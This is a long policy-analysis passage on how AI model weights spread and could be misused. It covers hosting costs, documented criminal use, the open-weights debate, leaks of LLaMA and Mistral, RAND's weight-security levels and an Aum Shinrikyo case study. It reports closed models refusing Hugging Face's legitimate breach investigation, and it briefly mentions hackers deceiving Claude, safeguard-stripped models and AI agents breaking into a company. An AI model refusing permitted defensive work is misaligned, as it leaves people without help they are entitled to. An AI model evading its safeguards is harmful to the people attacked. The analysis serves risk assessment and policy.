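A group could also pay a hosting company for each request instead of renting chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro. That much computing would cost about $22 million on Hopper chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, at $2 an hour per chip. AISI calculated that one full attempt at the simulated network attack with V4-Pro cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. V4-Pro got less far than the other models, but a user can afford many attempts at about a dollar each.

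Using a hosting company restores some of the control lost when the weights were released, since the company handles the requests and could in principle monitor them. But a customer who dislikes one company's rules can switch to another, or rent chips and run the model privately.

### Who is still left out

At these prices, a group still needs some tens of thousands of dollars to run K3 privately, and someone who can spread a model over several servers. That skill is much more common than the ability to train a frontier model. Some groups will also find it hard to rent dozens of advanced chips without attracting attention, though 64 chips are much less conspicuous than the thousand or so needed for a small training run.

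Groups that cannot train models can use small released ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. The finding is based on benchmarks, where small models probably look better than they do on long, difficult tasks. If it holds even roughly, a person with a good home computer can get a given capability about a year after the frontier reaches it, as long as somebody keeps publishing small models.

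Downloading a model's weights does not give a group the physical inputs that a biological attack needs, so most groups still lack the money and skill to carry one out. Cyberattacks need far fewer physical inputs, so released weights will probably make a difference there first.

### Documented misuse

Most of the criminal use of AI that investigators have documented so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In one case it lists, criminals were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and Google's analysts were highly confident that someone had used AI to help exploit the flaw. In another, OpenAI disrupted a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police.

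These cases came to light partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can search the logs of their closed models for misuse and publish what they find. Nobody has such logs for a model that runs on a criminal's own machines. To identify such a model, an investigator would have to seize the computer or recognise traces of the model in the attack itself. Most documented cases would therefore involve closed models even if criminals used open-weight models equally often.

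Some of the difference is probably real, though. Closed models are stronger and need no setup, and many criminals seem to have had little trouble using them under false pretences. The state-sponsored hackers who deceived Claude in 2025 could have used Chinese open-weight models without any risk of Anthropic noticing, but they chose Claude. That preference should weaken as closed models become harder to misuse and open ones improve. RUSI argues that British law enforcement should know how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use them routinely.

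There is even less evidence about terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave at least one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing. Open and closed models scored about the same in the form their developers released. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed always failed, and such versions of popular models appear within three days of release.

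Yet apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models. Its test also measures only whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. A complete and specific answer could still be wrong, or no better than what a search engine finds.

This may mean that terrorists have little use for these models, since attacks with vehicles and knives require no advice and more ambitious plans fail for lack of materials and nerve, or that they are using them unobserved. The first explanation has some support, because strong open-weight models have been available since early 2025 and nobody has publicly traced an attack to one. But that record covers only models of modest ability, so it is weak evidence about a future model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Özcan and colleagues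 warned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety, and that without systematic tests a government might learn only after a model's release that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering measures to make it harder for companies to use Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July more than two hundred companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed a letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published.

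The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that open models let many independent teams look for flaws and fix them. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and if a few companies own all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure.

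Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when models are free, so they have as much commercial interest in the outcome as Anthropic, which is on the other side. OpenAI's position is particularly unclear because it signed, yet The Decoder reports that it is said to be lobbying against open weights.

Dario Amodei replied that open models do help defenders, but that in biology attackers have a large advantage. He said a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He added that AI companies already see people trying to misuse closed models in cyber and biology.

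The two sides mostly discuss different dangers. The letter's security argument is about software, and the signatories do not mention biology. They offer no reason to think that wide access to a model would speed up the testing and manufacture of vaccines as much as it would speed up the design of a pathogen. Amodei has the better argument on biology, at least for a model that gives real help with the difficult steps.

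A recent cybersecurity incident is a good example for the signatories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used Chinese open-weight models to investigate. The advanced closed models had refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attack, according to a Hugging Face executive quoted by CBS News. The June export order had already shown defenders in allied countries that they could lose access to closed models overnight.

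But Hugging Face employs experts, and most organisations that attackers target do not. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the AI-run campaigns researchers have observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Owners could have fixed these without any model. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates gains nothing from K3's release, while its attackers gain a cheap tool that can work around the clock. The Firefox result supports the same conclusion, because the defender has to get the repair to every user, while the attacker needs only some who have not installed it.

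It therefore matters who gets access first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same capability without safeguards. Z.ai tried to create some of this time. Along with GLM-5.3, it published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source software projects, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders need flaws to be found before release, but two weeks is too short for volunteers to repair thousands of them, let alone for users to install the repairs.

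In software, releasing weights after months of work to fix flaws may well help defenders more than attackers, but releasing them without that work probably helps attackers more. In biology, giving defenders a head start of a few months changes little.

### One release supplies everyone

Z.ai alone decided to wait two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It could have waited a year or released them immediately, and any criminal group in the world could have the model from whatever date it chose. Özcan and colleagues found that developers had no common standard for such decisions, so one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another had judged too dangerous to release.

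The chance that someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model rises as more developers approach the frontier. Suppose that ten developers have reached a dangerous capability and that each has a one in ten chance of publishing weights at that level within a year. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if there are only two developers. The calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they are not. Once one developer has published, the others have less reason to hold back, but a government can order all the developers in its territory to keep a type of model closed.

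Controls that delay states therefore also affect how long everyone else can be denied a capability. If Chinese developers reach each level about half a year after American ones and publish at once, American secrecy keeps a capability from a group with $50,000 for about half a year, and from a person with a home computer for perhaps a year. If no developer publishes and nobody steals or leaks the weights, these people must wait until they can train such a model themselves, which would take even a group with $5 million between two and four years. Chip controls lengthen the wait in the first case and limit the number of developers whose restraint is needed, even when the controls are meant for military competition.

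Publishing weights matters much less to a state that can train its own models. China would have matched a published American model within months anyway, so an American company that releases dangerous weights gives Beijing a small head start, but gives terrorists a capability they could not otherwise have had for years. A Chinese release would also give terrorists that capability, but it would not give the United States a head start, because the United States already has a better model.

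Neither the American nor the Chinese government can deny access to dangerous AI on its own. Washington can test American models, restrict who uses them and guard their weights, but none of this affects weights that a Chinese company has posted for anyone to download. American companies, including OpenAI and Google, also release weights, and Chinese officials have no say in that. Still, companies in both countries can choose which models to release. Alibaba, for example, has published many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. Criminals could use either country's models to attack banks, hospitals and power grids in the other, which gives both governments a shared interest in denying access that they lack in military AI.

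An agreement on releases would be easier to monitor than one on training, because nobody can publish weights secretly. But a penalty after a breach comes too late, so models have to be tested before publication. The assessment of K3 came close to this. The British and American institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. They could report what the model could do, but they had no power to make Moonshot delay the release.

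## Stolen and leaked weights: LLaMA in 2023 and the security of AI companies since

Moonshot chose to publish Kimi K3's weights, but a developer can also lose control of weights it meant to keep private. A thief may copy them, or someone with authorized access may pass them on, as happened in the first big leak, of LLaMA in 2023.

### Leaks by people with permission

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights to approved applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. It judged each application separately and allowed only non-commercial research, partly to prevent misuse, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

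On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The model was shared as a torrent, which lets users download a file in pieces from one another's computers. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests citing copyright. One copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but a torrent has no central server from which Meta could have the file removed. Some 4chan users already claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

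Stanford researchers then trained LLaMA a little further on text from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a version that follows instructions. This cost less than $600, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. The researchers took Alpaca offline over safety concerns but left the instructions for recreating it on GitHub. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. It still favours openness, arguing that earlier open models had done much more good than harm.

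A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests it matched or beat Mistral's strongest published model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher, according to The Decoder. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, VentureBeat reports. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak to a customer but cannot undo it.

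Meta and Mistral had both given outsiders complete copies of their models, so any holder could leak them. A company that only rents out access keeps the weights. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 a small group from a private online forum began using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it found out how the group got in.

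Criminals also breached Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include model weights.

No AI company has publicly confirmed that hackers or spies stole the weights of a frontier model. But a skilled thief would leave few signs, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

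### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the security a company would need to stop different kinds of thieves. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and collected examples of past attacks. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from deceiving an employee to a military takeover. They estimated each method's chance of success for five classes of attacker, and defined five security levels, each meant to stop one more class.

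| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
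| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies, and top states in operations they can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations |

The researchers judged eight of the 38 routes to be out of reach for everyone below the state groups. On the other routes, states and amateurs can have very different chances of success. In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw in the software that trains and runs a model, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance.

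Those odds are for an ordinary technology company with basic protection, and success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. If a theft takes five independent steps, each as hard as this one, an attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each step succeeds about one time in three, and an attacker with a 20 per cent chance about once in 3,000. A fourfold difference at each step becomes a thousandfold difference overall, so extra layers of defence exclude weak attackers long before strong ones. However, there are many more weak attackers, and a thousand independent attempts by them would have a 27 per cent chance of at least one success.

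RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security services to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that made the theft a priority.

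### Where the companies stood in late 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for meeting the third level, adapted from a US government catalogue. They are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders by covering 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

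In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. A Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

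Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected to the assessments because RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating. But Anthropic had written in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. This admission is better evidence of the weakness against states than two anonymous sources are.

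The evidence that the companies can keep criminals out is weaker. A company just below SL3 fully meets only SL2, which is not meant to stop major criminal groups or insiders. RAND's researchers called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Some press accounts nevertheless took the rating to mean that the companies could keep criminals out.

The companies are at least working on the insider problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. In the filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs under false identities, said it expected more to do so, and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff.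 A disgruntled employee acting alone is an SL3 threat, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service may have the tools and patience of an SL4 attacker.

### States that can steal but cannot train

SL3 seems to fit the argument from training capacity well. It would protect weights from criminals and terrorists, who could not rebuild the model, but not from states, some of which could. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly this level of protection.

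But a state's ability to steal does not depend on its ability to train. RAND cites a 2015 estimate that North Korea spent 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget, or some $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. That is about the price of a frontier training run, but the chips are harder to get than the money. Running a stolen model the size of K3 would take only the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, and 64 chips are much easier to smuggle than 20,000.

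Stealing weights would give North Korea, and to a lesser extent Iran and Russia, immediate access to models they would otherwise wait years for. Security at SL3 therefore does not cover the states from which it would be most useful to protect weights. China is the state most likely to defeat any defence, but it would lose the least if the defence held, because it can train its own models.

SL4 fits the argument better. It should stop the standard operations of intelligence agencies, so that only top-priority operations by the most capable states could succeed. Russia might still succeed, since its hackers are much stronger than its AI developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly proposes that companies defend against at least SL4 attackers, including for models they use only internally.

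SL4 would be expensive and slow down researchers. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. RAND's version also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This limit becomes more useful as models grow. At one megabyte per second, the largest LLaMA model would take about a day and a half to copy at 16 bits per weight, and Kimi K3 would take 65 days. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

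Better AI models may also force companies to raise their defences against criminals. RAND's estimates describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. Since then, models have begun to complete simulated attacks on company networks. If such models let a criminal group do what only state hackers could do before, a company that stays at SL3 as RAND defined it will no longer be safe from criminals.

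### When the thief loses the file

A state that steals weights can lose them, sell them or give them away. The Centre for Future Generations warns that even a theft by one government for its own purposes could cause harm worldwide if the model leaks.

Governments have lost secrets of this kind. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret. The next month the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments later blamed on North Korea, used one of them to infect some 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Microsoft had already released a patch that owners could install to protect their computers, but no such patch exists for stolen weights, which keep working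 for whoever has them.

A poor state might also sell the weights it steals. The buyer would need only a copy of the file and hardware to run it, whereas a state that bought a centrifuge design also needed machines, parts and training.

Most governments would have reasons to keep stolen weights to themselves. Publishing or selling them would alert the owner to the theft and remove the thief's advantage over its rivals, and a model that can help design a pathogen could endanger the country that passed it on. These reasons make a deliberate transfer less likely, but they do little to prevent an accidental loss or a leak by an official.

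Suppose that each state holding the file has a 3 per cent chance per year of letting it reach others. The chance that the file gets out within three years is then about 9 per cent with one such state and about 37 per cent with five. The group with $5 million would have to wait about three years to train such a model itself, so a leak could remove much of the delay that denial was supposed to provide. The number of states that steal a model therefore matters even if each is careful, which is another reason to prefer SL4 to SL3.

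The danger is much smaller while Chinese companies keep publishing models a few months behind the frontier. A criminal who wants a stolen model can usually wait and download an equally good one. A leak from a government matters most when the model has a dangerous capability that every developer has decided not to release, because guarding the weights is then the main thing keeping that capability from terrorists.

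### What theft does to the delay

If China could steal every frontier model, controls would not even delay it. The delay at stake is modest. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, an estimate that agrees with those from benchmarks.

Some analysts think China has already stolen weights. The consultancy Gladstone AI, in a report cited by War on the Rocks (2025), judged that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important intellectual property at American laboratories, including model weights. The Cipher Brief argues that China has strong reasons to steal unreleased models, and cites a 150 per cent rise in China-related hacking in 2024.

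The behaviour of Chinese AI companies suggests that they do not have the weights of leading American models. They still trail the frontier, and American companies accuse them of using false accounts to distil Claude and other models, which they would have little need to do if they had the weights. China's intelligence services could still hold stolen weights and withhold them from Chinese companies to keep the theft secret, and neither benchmarks nor published models would reveal this.

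Even a successful theft gives China only one model. China can use it at once, but to keep up after the next release it has to steal again or train a successor itself. It also needs chips to run the model. A few thousand would probably be enough for an intelligence agency or a group of military planners, but not for an economy the size of China's. With a stolen model, China can therefore avoid delays in espionage and weapons research, while chip controls still slow its wider use of AI.

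A state can also learn from American companies without taking any weights, by distilling their models or stealing their research ideas. RAND finds such ideas harder to protect than weights, because so many people know them, but thinks companies can still reduce the risk substantially.

A few months of secrecy can matter a great deal for encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other American agencies said that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Eight large technology companies urged everyone to switch to new encryption methods as soon as possible. This will take time, and a rival that stole the discoveries before the switch was complete could read messages that defenders had expected to be safe for years. Better protection of weights would help only if the rival needed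 the model. A method for breaking a code may be short enough for an employee to memorize.

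## Aum Shinrikyo: what a wealthy cult could build

A terrorist group needs stolen or published weights only if it cannot train a model itself. Most groups cannot, since they have little money and few scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had plenty of both and wanted to kill huge numbers of people. It is therefore a hard test of the premise that terrorists cannot gather the resources for a training run.

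### Money, members and front companies

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse, later taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the last step to the 1990 parliamentary elections, on which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

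*The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, estimates Aum's wealth at $300 million to $1 billion. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts it above $1 billion. Japanese police estimated ¥430 million in 1989 and ¥100 billion (a little over $1 billion at the time) in 1995, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack, Aum is a shadow*. The money came from savings that members handed over on joining, from businesses that members staffed, and from fraud and extortion.

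By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan. The Senate investigators counted 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. In Russia, Aum recruited mainly disaffected students. According to a Russian press report, its entry form asked them to choose from 24 fields of study, of which physics, chemistry and biology were the most popular. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* adds that many recruits were young graduates from elite families.

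The cult also bought equipment and land abroad without much difficulty. It acquired a helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and from 1987 its New York office sought computer hardware and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. In 1993 it wanted a remote sheep station in Western Australia with a known uranium deposit. After the owner refused a cash offer, the cult set up two companies and bought the 500,000 acres through one of them for about $400,000. Its representatives told a consulting geologist that they hoped to export the ore in drums. A senior American law enforcement official later told the Senate investigators that the cult had not been "on our radar screen."

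### Why the biology failed and the chemistry partly worked

The fullest account of the weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), published by the think tank CNAS. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

Aum made two serious attempts at biological weapons, the first with botulinum toxin and the second with anthrax. In 1990 its members sprayed what they believed to be the toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. They harmed nobody. Three years later they spread anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, again without a human casualty. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

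The cult's scientists lacked the right experience. The head of the biological work was a virologist who had little practice with bacteria, and Danzig holds that such work requires hands-on skill that people acquire only in a laboratory. Chemical weapons needed less of this skill. A trained chemist could follow a recipe, and the cult could buy what it needed on the open market, as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports. Aum's sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, but the cult had wanted far more deaths.

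Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and senior leaders even drove the trucks. This kept the secret but limited the programme to those few people's skills. The same leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The cult also ignored its own evidence. Mice that received the supposed toxin showed no effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned never became ill, yet the spraying went ahead. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid cult is badly suited to sound scientific judgement, and these episodes support his view.

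The police hardly interfered with Aum, but when they did, the effects were large. In autumn 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical plant on the land. Aum feared a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. The cult's advantage was persistence. Danzig and colleagues write, in a passage quoted in Fox News' *Study*, that "terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Aum took about five years from its first attempts to the Tokyo attack.

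### What the same money would buy today

The earlier formula for waiting times implies that a group this rich could soon afford a training run. In the table, the cost of a frontier run still starts at $500 million and falls by a factor of g each year.

| Budget | Share of Aum's estimated wealth | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All of the higher estimate | None | None |
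| $300 million | All of the lower estimate | 5.6 months | 3.4 months |
| $100 million | A tenth of the higher estimate | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| $30 million | A tenth of the lower estimate | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

The lower rows are more realistic. Much of the cult's wealth was in land, buildings and businesses, and it had members to house and feed. It was apparently short of cash in February 1995, when its members abducted an estate agent to extract money for the cult, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Bleek says that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, which suggests a budget below $30 million. However, American prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so counting the cult's wealth in today's dollars would shorten each wait at g = 3 by up to seven and a half months.

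These sums are large by the standards of AI development. Thirty million dollars would rent about 6,000 chips for 100 days, or pay for at least five training runs like the one for the South Korean model A.X K1. A hundred million is about the estimated rent for the cluster that may have trained Kimi K3. Experiments and failed runs would add to the cost.

The formula assumes a constant budget, but Aum's wealth grew quickly. If the two police estimates are comparable, it multiplied about 230-fold in six years, or 2.5-fold a year. For a budget that grows by a factor h each year, the waiting time becomes

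t = ln(C/B) / (ln(g) + ln(h))

A group with $3 million, about what the police thought Aum had in 1989, would wait 4.7 years to afford training at g = 3 if its budget never changed. If its budget grew 2.5-fold a year, it would wait 2.5 years. Few organisations grow that fast, and the 1989 figure may omit assets the police had not found. Still, a government that considers only a group's current funds may overestimate how long the price of training will keep it out.

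A cult as rich as Aum could pay for a training run at today's frontier level within about three years, and perhaps immediately. On money alone, Aum is a counterexample to the premise that terrorists cannot afford to train dangerous AI.

### Silence, chips and years of work

Skilled people are harder to get than money. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released K3, whereas Aum trusted about a dozen people with its secrets. The cult kept its members quiet partly through murder and partly by involving them in crimes, which made leaving dangerous. Such methods can keep a small group of believers together, but they would not work for hiring engineers who have other offers and whose former colleagues would notice if they disappeared.

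An AI project, however, needs much less secrecy than a weapons laboratory. A training run for a general model looks the same whether the owner intends to sell a chatbot or plan an attack. Rank-and-file members of Aum helped in its weapons plants, often without knowing what they were making, and engineers at an apparently ordinary AI company would have even less reason for suspicion. Only the people who later used the model would have to know its purpose. The purpose would be harder to hide if the group wanted a capability that other developers had deliberately left out, because someone would have to collect specialised data on subjects such as pathogens and explain to the staff why the company wanted it.

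Export controls would probably not have kept chips from Aum either. Until the attack it was a legally registered religious organisation in a country allied with the United States, and it ran computer businesses, so a seller would have seen a Japanese company buying hardware. An order for six thousand chips would be conspicuous, and a data centre for them would draw about eight megawatts, but a customer who rents chips needs no building or power supply of its own. The checks on cloud customers that Sytsma recommends would be more relevant, because they cover who is behind a company and what it wants the chips for. Such a check can still fail, as in the Australian purchase, where the owner of the sheep station was wary of cash but accepted a buyer that the cult had set up for the purpose.

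The remaining obstacle is time, since the cult would have to build a team, learn from failed runs and keep going for perhaps several years without losing its leader's interest. Asahara's followers also pursued plasma guns and an earthquake machine, and Bleek describes their purchases of military hardware as marked by short attention spans. A leader who hears only good news could easily pay for a useless model. Engineers can measure their progress clearly by testing a model every day, but Aum also had clear results from its tests on mice and ignored them.

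Police disruption would do less damage to an AI project. Aum lost equipment and more than a year of work when it dismantled its laboratories in 1990. An AI group that fears a raid on its office can copy its code and weights to a disk and carry on elsewhere with rented chips. AI work is also less likely to attract the neighbours' attention. The anthrax the cult released from a building in a residential district smelled so bad that neighbours complained and the police took samples, though nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

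A competent team can imitate an older model by following instructions, as the cult did in its chemistry, because developers publish detailed accounts of how they trained open-weight models and much of the necessary software is free. Training at the frontier takes hands-on skill, like the cult's biology, because engineers have to diagnose failures that nobody has described. A secretive group with money would therefore probably manage a run like A.X K1's long before it managed one like K3's, and would stay further behind than the formula implies.

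### Other rich groups that trained nothing

Some violent and criminal groups have had more money than Aum. Estimates of Islamic State's income in 2014, when it held oilfields and taxed millions of people, reach nearly $2 billion. American prosecutors say that LockBit, a ransomware group, took at least $500 million in ransoms in about four years. Nobody has publicly reported that either group, or any similar group, trained a capable general model.

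This is weak evidence in the case of Islamic State, which lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and so was never rich at a time when training such a model was an obvious thing to do. It would have had difficulty anyway, because holding a city gave it buildings and a university but also gave its enemies fixed targets. Aircraft could have destroyed a data centre within days of its discovery.

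Ransomware groups are the better comparison, because they have had plenty of money since AI models became useful and they employ programmers. In 2022 an insider leaked the internal chats of Conti, one of the largest. The chats showed a business with salaried staff and a recruitment department, and some recruits apparently did not know they were working for criminals. So a criminal organisation can hire technical people by deception, as a hostile AI company would have to. The leak also shows how badly such an organisation keeps secrets, since one angry insider exposed it.

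Ransomware groups probably don't train models because they have no need to. They want money, and a model someone else trained is good enough for writing malicious code and deceptive emails. WormGPT, a chatbot that a developer sold to criminals in 2023, was reportedly an adaptation of the open-weight model GPT-J. Mexican cartels have similarly used drones without having to invent them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023.

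Few groups combine great wealth with a wish for mass killing. Ransomware groups want their victims alive so that they can pay. Kempkey and colleagues add that groups with close ties to a local population hold back from indiscriminate violence because they would lose recruits and support. Aum had no such ties outside its own membership. Hardly any group has had the money, the motive and the opportunity together, so the absence of any terrorist training run is weak evidence that rich groups cannot do it.

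### When downloading is not enough

There is a strong case that a new Aum would never train a model either. For about $92,000 a month, it could rent the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running K3, so $30 million would last 27 years. Training its own model would use up the whole sum and produce something worse. As long as developers publish models a few months behind the frontier, a group gains almost nothing from training its own unless it wants a capability that no published model has.

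If developers withheld a dangerous capability from every published model, a group that wanted it would still have cheaper options than training a model from scratch. It could take the best open-weight model and train it further on specialised data, which might restore part of what the developers left out. It could also steal the weights of a closed model, and a modern equivalent of Aum would probably place a member in an AI company before building one of its own. Aum had some talent for infiltration. The Senate investigators found that it had placed members in the Japanese police and armed forces, and confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to the cult. Aum also apparently tried to steal anthrax from a laboratory and, when this failed, got some from a sympathiser.

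Aum was not always so economical. It bought AK-47 rifles but also bought equipment to make its own copies, and it avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because it feared the orders could be traced. A group that distrusts outsiders or believes in its own scientific destiny may train its own model even when a cheaper route exists.

Training capacity therefore matters only when a group cannot get a model another way. If every developer withholds a capability and guards it well, a group with $5 million would have to wait two to four years on the earlier estimate, while one with $100 million would wait roughly one to one and a half. The better the controls on released and stolen weights work, the more denial depends on noticing the few rich groups that could train their own models. Governments would have to watch large chip rentals as well as the models themselves.

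### What a model would add to an attack

Even a successful training run would give a group like Aum only a model. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Expected harm is the product of the attempt rate (how often groups try such attacks), the success rate (the share that succeed) and severity (the harm a successful attack does). A model that doubles the attempt rate and triples the success rate therefore raises expected harm sixfold, even if severity stays the same. If any of the three is close to zero, large increases in the others add little expected harm.

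Aum's biological programme made many attempts, and all of them failed. Since such a group already has the motive and the money, an AI model would matter mainly by raising its success rate. Kempkey and colleagues think AI guidance differs from a manual because it can answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong, without the risk of confiding in another person. The cult's virologist lacked roughly this kind of help.

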